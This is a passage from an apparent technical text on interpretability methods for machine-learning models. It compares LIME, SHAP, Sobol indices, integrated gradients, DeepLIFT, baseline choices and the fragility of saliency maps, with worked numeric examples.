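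The first fit also predicts 0.75 for the original input, where the true output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original model is highly nonlinear even near the input. They recommend measuring the error of the fit on the perturbed copies, which requires no extra queries. The choice of parts also limits what the fit can explain. For example, the presence or absence of individual superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro".

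LIME can nevertheless expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same pattern.

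### Averaging over subsets of features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a solution from game theory. Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP the features are the players, and a feature's attribution is the average effect of adding it, over every order in which the features could be added one by one. With M features, this is

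φᵢ = sum over subsets S without i of (|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!) · (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The factorials give the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

For f = x₁ · x₂, the features can be introduced in either order. The first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature averages 0.5, and the scores add up to the output. For the loan model's score, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. These are the same contributions as before, with the average applicant as the baseline.

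Lundberg and Lee list three desirable properties of attributions and show that only Shapley values have all three. First, the attributions should satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to the difference between the model's output and its expected output when no features are known. Second, a missing feature should get zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, that feature's attribution should not fall.

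The proof applies only once the analyst has decided how to calculate v(S), and there are several reasonable ways to represent a missing feature. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, though people sometimes read it that way.

Exact Shapley values are also expensive. The loan model's three features have only 8 subsets, but 196 image patches have about 10^59. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by sampling subsets and fitting a linear model, as LIME does. It replaces LIME's weights with

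weight of a copy with s features present = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With these weights and all the subsets, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If there are 10 features, a copy with one feature present has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five has a weight of 0.0014. A copy with only one feature missing also has a weight of 0.1. LIME would give the nearly complete copy much more weight than the nearly empty one because it is closer to the original.

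### Learning the smallest mask

Instead of averaging over many masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single good one. Their mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). They look for the mask that minimises

λ · (sum over pixels of 1 − m) + f(image after applying m)

The first term penalises deleting too much, and the second is low when the model no longer recognises the object. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Gradient descent finds the mask, usually in 300 steps, so the method requires gradients as well as queries.

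They also describe a reverse version, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. The two versions can give different answers. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), deleting either feature brings the output to 0, so the best deletion mask removes only x₁ or only x₂. A mask that preserves the output must keep both.

The search also tends to find masks that fool the network. In a photograph of a cup, one mask added intricate swirls along the rim instead of deleting the cup. Fong and Vedaldi made this less likely by learning a coarse mask, penalising irregular shapes and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search. An advantage of their method is that an analyst can verify the result directly. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but covering the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

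These fixes added more constants to choose. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) objects that a mask's score, area and smoothness are in different units, so it is unclear what balancing them means. Its method holds the area constant and finds the best mask of that size. It repeats the search for several areas and reports the smallest that keeps the score high enough. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% of the image and blurring the rest produced a higher score than the whole image.

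### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices come from global sensitivity analysis. The analyst varies all the features at random and works out how much of the variance in the output is due to each. Every feature has two indices:

first-order index of i = variance of (the mean output for each value of feature i) / variance of the output

total index of i = mean of (the variance left when all the other features are fixed) / variance of the output

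The first-order index measures what the feature does alone. The total index also includes everything it does in combination with other features.

Suppose the features of f = x₁ · x₂ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. For any fixed value of x₁, the mean output is zero because x₂ averages zero. The same holds with the features swapped, so both first-order indices are 0. When x₂ is fixed and only x₁ varies, the output has a variance of x₂²/3, because x₁ has a variance of 1/3. Averaged over all values of x₂, this is 1/9. The variance of the output when both features vary is also 1/9, so the total index of x₁ is 1, and by symmetry so is that of x₂.

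An analyst who computed only first-order indices would conclude that neither feature mattered. The total indices are more informative, but they add up to 2 because each includes the whole interaction. Occlusion likewise credited each feature with the entire output at (1, 1).

Fel and colleagues use Sobol indices to explain the classification of a single image. Their variables are the 121 cells of an 11 by 11 mask, each of which dims part of the image by a random amount. They draw two sets of 32 masks, A and B. For each cell i, they also make a set Cᵢ, which is identical to A except that the values of cell i come from B. The total index is then

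total index of cell i ≈ mean of (f(A) − f(Cᵢ))² / (2 · variance of f(A))

This requires 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 queries. Comparing the two indices shows which regions depend on others. In one photograph of a lynx, the ear tips mattered only if an eye was visible. Neither index shows whether a region counts for or against the class, so Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

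The standard formulas assume that the variables are independent. Random masks meet this condition by design, whereas applicants' incomes and debts probably do not.

The indices also depend on how the analyst perturbs the input. If masks between 0 and 1 multiply the two features of f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), each first-order index is 3/7 and each total index is 4/7, instead of 0 and 1. The choice of perturbation also affected Fel and colleagues' results on film reviews. Their masks deleted about half the words, often including the ones that decided the prediction, and deleting one word at a time identified important words better than their method did. When their masks deleted far fewer words, the two methods performed about equally well.

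### What the queries cost

The table gives typical costs for one 224 by 224 image.

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion with 16 by 16 patches | 196 |
| Learned mask | about 300 forward and backward passes |
| LIME | 1,000 or more |
| Sobol indices with an 11 by 11 mask | 3,936 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Nudging every pixel | 50,176 |
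| Exact Shapley values for 196 patches | about 10^59 |

A method's running time depends on more than the number of runs, because a computer can process many perturbed images together, while each step of learning a mask has to wait for the previous one. When Fel and colleagues timed several methods on the same network and graphics processor, a plain gradient took 0.03 seconds, Sobol indices 6.4, RISE 13.2 and Fong and colleagues' masks 26.5.

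Random sampling also leaves noise in the result. Fel and colleagues found that RISE maps made with 7,000 queries had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with those made with 10,000, compared with 0.97 for Sobol maps. Some of the detail in a RISE map is therefore likely to change if the analyst runs the method again.

### What should replace a missing feature?

Few models accept inputs with missing values, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value with another. In the loan model, setting an applicant's debt to zero describes someone with no debt, which gives a better score, rather than someone whose debt is unknown.

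For images, the simplest replacement is a fixed colour such as black or grey. With black, regions that are already black get a score of zero, as they do with gradient times input. A fixed colour can also introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges but keeps the rough colours, and a good classifier can often identify what was in a small blurred region.

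The flood maps show that a replacement can be misleading. Water looks dark in radar images, so the network treats the darkest value, a common choice for blanking out a region, as water. Schlegel and Hänsch found that it treated random noise the same way. They compared five replacements: the darkest value, the average of a class, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the region's own pixels in shuffled order. These replacements sometimes produced contradictory maps.

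In tabular data, analysts often replace a removed feature with values from other records and average the model's outputs. Sarpong and Commey distinguish *marginal* replacement, which draws values without regard to the remaining features, from *conditional* replacement, which draws only values that are plausible given those features. The two give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise.

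Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 for the input being explained. Marginal replacement gives x₁ a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0, which accurately describes the model. But it requires running the model on inputs where the features differ, which never occur in the data. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs, but it gives each feature 0.5 even though the model ignores x₂, because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output.

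*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) concludes that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data. For checking what a model computes, marginal replacement seems the better default, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the strange inputs it creates. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, but their practical approximations assume independent features, which makes the replacement marginal. Two analysts can therefore report "SHAP values" that mean different things.

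### Inputs unlike the training data

A model's response to a strange input may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". An attribution method would have treated those irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

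Masking generally pushed predictions towards "healthy", so the errors were not random. Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on original and masked inputs. The bias tends to vary with the fraction of the input that is missing, so it may affect methods that remove half the features at once differently from methods that remove one.

One remedy is to make the replacement more realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) modifies LIME so that an image-generating model fills in the missing superpixels from their surroundings, instead of filling them with their average colour. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which is close to the comparison a doctor would want. But a generator may put back what the analyst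 meant to remove. Given an image of a dog with its face removed, it may well generate another face, and the face will then appear unimportant. The explanation also depends on the generator, which has faults of its own.

Developers can also change the model, either by training it on masked inputs or, with some architectures, by making it skip the missing parts. Both methods require control of the model, and retraining produces a new model whose explanations may not apply to the original. Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in support for missing data could even make the bias worse on two medical datasets.

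Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its class scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. This reduced the bias for medical images, text and tables, and often worked at least as well as retraining. On the brain scans, it also improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced.

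The correction takes little computation, but it may remove some real effects. The fitting process favours the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour itself and the prediction should change. Also, the resulting attributions explain the corrected model rather than the original.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of replacement matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that it strongly affects which attribution methods perform best in tests that delete or insert features, but Schlegel and Hänsch cite work by Pihlgren and Främling in which the method of dividing and sampling the image could matter more than the formula for the scores.

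*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines for a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input. The choice among five constant colours made almost no difference. On one network, their deletion scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.537 to 0.538. Using an image with shuffled blocks as the baseline raised the score to 0.659. The effects of the other baselines varied between networks.

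So the choice between black and grey may matter less than the choice between a constant colour and something else, at least for that method. But these scores are averages over many images, and similar averages can hide large differences between individual maps. To explain a single decision, an analyst can repeat the analysis with a second replacement, which doubles the computation. If the two maps conflict, neither is safe to rely on by itself. Agreement is encouraging, although two unrealistic replacements could distort the model's output in the same way.

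## Why can a feature that matters receive a score of zero?

A gradient measures the response to a very small change. If the output has gone flat at the input, the gradient is zero, even for a feature that did a great deal to bring the output to that level. Researchers call this condition saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A model with one feature, x, has an output that equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

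The logistic function flattens gradually, with its slope, p(1 − p), falling from 0.2445 at a score of 0.3 to 0.0025 at a score of 6. In the loan model, someone who earns $275,000, owes $15,000 and lives outside the district has a score of 6.6 − 0.6 = 6 and a 0.998 probability of approval. The derivative of that probability with respect to income is 0.003, about a hundredth of its value for the first applicant. Yet without any income, this applicant's probability would drop to 0.354.

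Differentiating the class score solves the problem for the loan model, whose score is linear. It may not help with a deep network, where saturation can occur in any layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives the example of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and control their memory with functions that flatten at both ends. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee faded photographs in from a baseline image and recorded a classifier's output for the correct class. The output rose early and then barely changed, so the gradient at the complete photograph can be small even for the pixels that identify the object.

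### Redundant features

Removing a feature is a larger change than nudging it, and for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) it gives the right answer. It fails when another feature can take over. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is zero for both features. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, and only setting both to 0 lowers it. A classifier that recognises a dog equally well from either of two dogs in a photograph would behave like this, and occlusion would score each dog at zero.

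LIME can fail in the same way. It gives each feature 0.5 if all four copies of the input count equally, but both coefficients shrink towards zero as the weights concentrate on copies close to the original. Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever feature is added first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. RISE gives each feature 1 and would give an irrelevant third feature 0.75, so the two that matter still score higher.

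An analyst could also remove features in pairs, but this takes 19,110 queries for an image with 196 patches and would still miss a clue that appears three times.

### Second derivatives

Baehrens and colleagues discussed zero gradients in 2009. In their example, three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the other two. Only a point's horizontal position affects its class. But the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero in every direction, including the horizontal one.

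They suggested using second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. The matrix of second derivatives is called the Hessian, and its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points in the direction in which the probability of leaving the class grows fastest. Suppose that probability is 1 − exp(−x₁²). At (0, 0) its second derivative is 2 along x₁ and 0 along x₂, so the method correctly identifies x₁. The result has no sign because moving either way along x₁ makes the class less likely.

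This remedy works at a peak but not on a plateau. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), every derivative is zero at x = 2. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that their approach gives no meaningful explanation in flat regions. When they used bell-shaped curves to approximate a classifier, they could widen the curves to recover some slope, but only at points fairly close to a class boundary. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, has a similar limit because the noise must be large enough to move some copies to where the function slopes.

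### Integrated gradients

If the output at the input differs from the output at a baseline, there must be a slope somewhere between them. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A point on this line is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα, and the output changes by

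df = sum over features i of (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · dα

Each term in this sum belongs to one feature. Adding up a feature's terms along the whole line gives its integrated gradient:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Summing the integrated gradients of all the features adds up the small changes df, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the total is f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness.

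For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half. Multiplying its average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also reaches the plateau halfway, so each feature gets 0.5. The wealthy loan applicant's income gets 0.547 and debt gets −0.050, which add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.998. Gradient times input gives only 0.016 and −0.001.

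Removing a redundant feature does not change the output, even if the feature has a score of 0.5. The score also falls as the number of interchangeable features grows, from 0.5 each with two features to 0.1 each with ten.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · (sum over k from 1 to m of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues found that calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the analyst should use more points. In the one-feature example, 20 points give an attribution of 0.9 and 200 give 0.99.

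The method also helped them find a design fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it treated atoms as identical if they were of the same type and had the same number of each type of bond.

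### Is integrated gradients the only sound method?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could not find an experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Integrated gradients satisfies their Sensitivity(a) axiom because of completeness, which means that the feature scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the entire change.

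Their other main axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they produce the same output for every input, however their layers are arranged. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function a network computes.

Many methods satisfy both axioms, so the researchers needed further conditions to single out theirs. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the rule that unused features get zero. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which requires that two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines always receive equal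 credit.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to both claims. Averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also have the properties in the first claim. Symmetry is too weak to support the second claim because it restricts the path only when two features have equal values and equal baselines, so the path can bend in other cases.

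Their corrected theorem adds two conditions. The method must use a single path on which no feature moves backwards, and its attributions must stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The second condition forces the path to keep the same shape for every input. If symmetry is also required, integrated gradients is the only method that qualifies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms that do not assume a path.

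These results apply only where the integral exists. It does not exist for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink wherever the two features are equal, and they are equal at every point on that line. The theorems also do not determine which baseline to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference, but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's activation differs. In place of a unit's derivative, the backward pass then uses a multiplier:

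multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input

This is known as the Rescale rule. The multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do, and the resulting attributions satisfy completeness.

The network for min(1, x₁ + x₂) computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the derivative at (1, 1) is 0. Carrying the multiplier back through the two minus signs gives each feature an attribution of 0.5, the same as integrated gradients.

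The multipliers belong to individual units, however, so DeepLIFT's results can depend on how a network divides up its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

first network = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

second network = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, and they give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) that output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the input to the first network's final ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5 and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the final ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

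DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could produce either version because of something as trivial as the random starting weights. This is a serious fault if the explanation is meant to describe the model's behaviour, because an applicant's explanation could change after an update that changed no decisions. It matters less to a developer who wants to know how a particular network computes its output.

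Guided backpropagation can give a misleading zero even without saturation, because it discards negative signals. At (3, 1), raising x₂ lowers the output, but the method gives x₂ a score of zero.

### Choosing a baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits an integrated gradient into two factors, the feature's distance from its baseline and the gradients accumulated along the line from the baseline to the input. The attribution is zero if either is zero.

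When a feature equals its baseline value, the distance is zero, so a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, as with occlusion. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which integrated gradients did not highlight the black parts of the animal. They also imagine a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a fatal level that a baseline of zero would give no importance.

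Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives for images:

| Baseline | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Simple, and contains no object | Gives black pixels no credit |
| The valid image furthest from the input | No pixel matches its baseline | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred copy | A natural picture of missing detail | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
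| Random noise | Favours no particular colour | Some pixels match by chance |

Averaging the results over many random baselines removes the accidental matches. Expected gradients does this with baselines usually drawn from the training data, but the analyst must then choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single image.

Changing the baseline can change the explanation. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate attributions of 0.5 each from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ from (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each explains the change in f from its own baseline. In the second case, x₁ is already at its final value, so only x₂ can explain the change.

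Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to give it an "elephant" score of zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the alteration. Shrikumar and colleagues instead advise analysts to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they got sensible results by averaging over shuffled versions of the original sequence.

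That advice suits specialised data, which may have no neutral input. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) concerns microscope slides, which its model receives as lists of numbers describing small patches. A baseline of zeros could have an unintended meaning, and a baseline made from the average patch tended to favour the more common class. For slides with tumours, the researchers instead used patches from slides without tumours as the baseline, and they report clearer maps. These maps explain what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to make the baseline less arbitrary and notes that most average over, construct or weight several baselines, which the analyst still has to choose.

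### Choosing a path

The accumulated gradients can also be zero for a feature that matters. One example is f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₂ is three times x₁, so the output equals x₁ and the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. But setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, just as setting x₁ to 0 would.

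| Function and input | Gradient | Effect of removing each feature | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the last two columns somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients credits the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values credit both features because neither changes the output alone. A score of zero is misleading for someone asking whether the model needs x₂. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule has the same weakness. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each feature 0.5.

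Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a case that favours integrated gradients. For f = x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2), Shapley values again split the credit equally, which they call naive. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, in proportion to the number of times each input appears as a factor.

Any path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same total, but each feature's share can differ. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), a path that raises x₁ to 1 before moving x₂ gives all the credit to x₁, and the opposite order gives it all to x₂. Shapley values average the attributions from the two orders.

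Most recent work on paths aims to reduce noise. Along a straight path, every pixel of an image brightens at the same rate, and the intermediate blended images may produce erratic gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) proposed a path that adapts to the model and reveals the least important features first. Sarpong and Commey note that this method keeps completeness but not symmetry. Other methods gradually sharpen a blurred image or use an image-generating model to keep the intermediate images realistic.

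*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path from the baseline to the image that adds broad structure before fine detail. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into a sum of patterns, each with its own strength. At the usual setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half as strong fades in between 30% and 70% of the way along, and the weakest fade in over roughly the last 40%.

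Kim and colleagues scored methods by how the classifier's confidence changed as they inserted or deleted pixels in order of attribution. On ImageNet photographs and one standard network, the straight line scored 0.159, Guided Integrated Gradients 0.251, the sharpening path 0.312 and their own path 0.342. Their path took only about 16% longer than the straight line. But the sharpening path did better on photographs of pets with the same type of network, and in a small test on text, their path had no advantage over the straight line. They state that their argument for the path does not guarantee faithfulness.

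The baselines differed too. The straight line started from a black image and the sharpening path from a blurred one, so some of the sharpening path's advantage may come from its starting point.

Some variants make saturation worse. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the results from baselines placed along the line between the original baseline and the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2, spreading these baselines evenly reduces the attribution from 1 to 0.25, since half of them lie on the plateau. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, rather than to the full change in output.

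### When the whole path is flat

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give an example in which integrated gradients is zero for every feature:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0)

Along the line, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. It never becomes positive, so the output and its gradient are zero throughout. But at (2.1, 0) the output is 0.1, so the model does depend on x₁.

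The example satisfies completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. The output is 0 at both, and the attributions sum to 0 − 0 = 0. Pramanik and colleagues regard the result as a failure to detect influence. They are right if the analyst wants to know what could alter the output, but the result is a reasonable answer if the analyst wants to know why the output differs from the baseline's.

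They also call the change needed to activate the ReLU small, but x₁ has to rise by more than 2, which is more than it changed from the baseline. The second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, so the part of their method that relies on them would not help here.

A different path cannot help unless it overshoots, because any path on which both features only increase keeps their sum at or below zero, well below 2. Changing how the method divides credit cannot help either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes a family of methods that divide the change in output at each step among the features. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the gradient, and another method roughly in proportion to the gradient's square. If the output never changes along the path, these methods give every feature a score of zero.

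Changing the baseline to (2, 2), where the output is 2, helps because the line to (0, 0) then crosses the slope, and each feature gets −1. A newer alternative, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), replaces the single moving point with a spread of possible inputs that narrows as the method reveals information about the features. It attributes the change in the model's average output over that spread to the features, and it preserves completeness. If the initial spread included points where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2, the average output would start above zero and fall to zero, giving the method a change to attribute. The analyst would still have to choose the width of the initial spread.

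## Why do saliency maps change when the input barely changes?

Saliency maps can differ greatly between two nearly identical photographs, even when a model classifies both the same way. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. But the 1,000 most salient pixels in the original and altered photographs overlapped by less than 30% on average, whether the maps came from plain gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients.

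The new maps were still related to the old ones, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of about 50,000 would overlap by only 2%. The random changes mostly rearranged small details in the maps and kept their overall shape. Random noise is therefore fairly unlikely to undermine the conclusion that the network relied on the dog, but it can undermine conclusions about individual pixels.

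Changes of the same size altered the map far more when the researchers chose them for that purpose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the most salient region moved to a cloud above the truck, although the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could produce almost any map they wanted. One photograph of a dog kept its predicted class but received the saliency map of a photograph of a cat. They had similar success with six explanation methods, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation.

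Yeh and colleagues measure this kind of instability with max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity at x = largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x

Here Φ(x) is the list of attributions at x, and the double bars mean the length of the difference between two lists. Dividing by the distance between the inputs could give a ratio with no upper limit, because a ReLU network's gradient can jump between two inputs however close they are. Max-sensitivity is finite as long as the attributions are. In practice, researchers estimate it from a few random neighbours of x, which may miss the worst one, so the true value can be much higher than the estimate.

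The function f = max(x₁, x₂) shows how a map can change completely. At (1, 0.99), only x₁ affects the output, so the gradient is (1, 0). Raising x₂ by 0.02 moves the output from 1 to 1.01 and changes the gradient to (0, 1). With r = 0.02, the max-sensitivity is √2, the distance between those two gradients.

Saliency maps are unstable for three main reasons. The gradients of deep networks can be noisy, the learned function can curve sharply, and some attribution methods respond to input changes that do not affect the model's output. The first two overlap, since a gradient that varies erratically also indicates high curvature.

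### Noisy gradients in deep networks

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how an untrained network's gradient varies from one input to the next. With one layer of ReLUs, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, a graph of the gradient looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. The researchers call such gradients shattered.

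In their mathematical model, each input activates half of the ReLUs in a layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the ReLUs active in common. A unit that is active for one input therefore has only an even chance of being active for the other. The gradient is a sum over all the paths that run through active units, and each extra layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. After L layers,

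correlation between the gradients at two inputs = 1/2^L

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, suffer much less. With a standard form of normalisation and some rescaling, their correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For 100 layers, the model predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the rescaling.

This result doesn't apply directly to saliency maps. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Their calculation also concerns typical pairs of inputs, and two nearly identical photographs would activate many more of the same units than a typical pair.

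However, some evidence suggests that the noise survives training. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) took a trained image classifier and gradually moved a photograph towards a copy that a person could not tell from the original. Along the way, the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel fluctuated sharply, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly. The demonstration covers only one pixel, but it fits the results from Ghorbani and colleagues' 512 photographs.

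### Curvature

The second derivatives determine how much the gradient changes. If the input moves from x to x + δ, then

gradient at x + δ − gradient at x ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same for every input.

Ghorbani and colleagues apply this formula to a very simple nonlinear model, S = g(w · x), which passes a weighted sum of the features through a curve g. The gradient is g′(w · x) times w, and Hδ is g″(w · x) times (w · δ) times w. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative change in each feature's score:

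relative change = (w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

Suppose δ changes each of d features by ε, with the same sign as that feature's weight. Then w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has Euclidean length 1 and its weights are equal in size, each has absolute value 1/√d, so w · δ is ε√d. √d is about 55 for a small CIFAR-10 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 388 for a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528.

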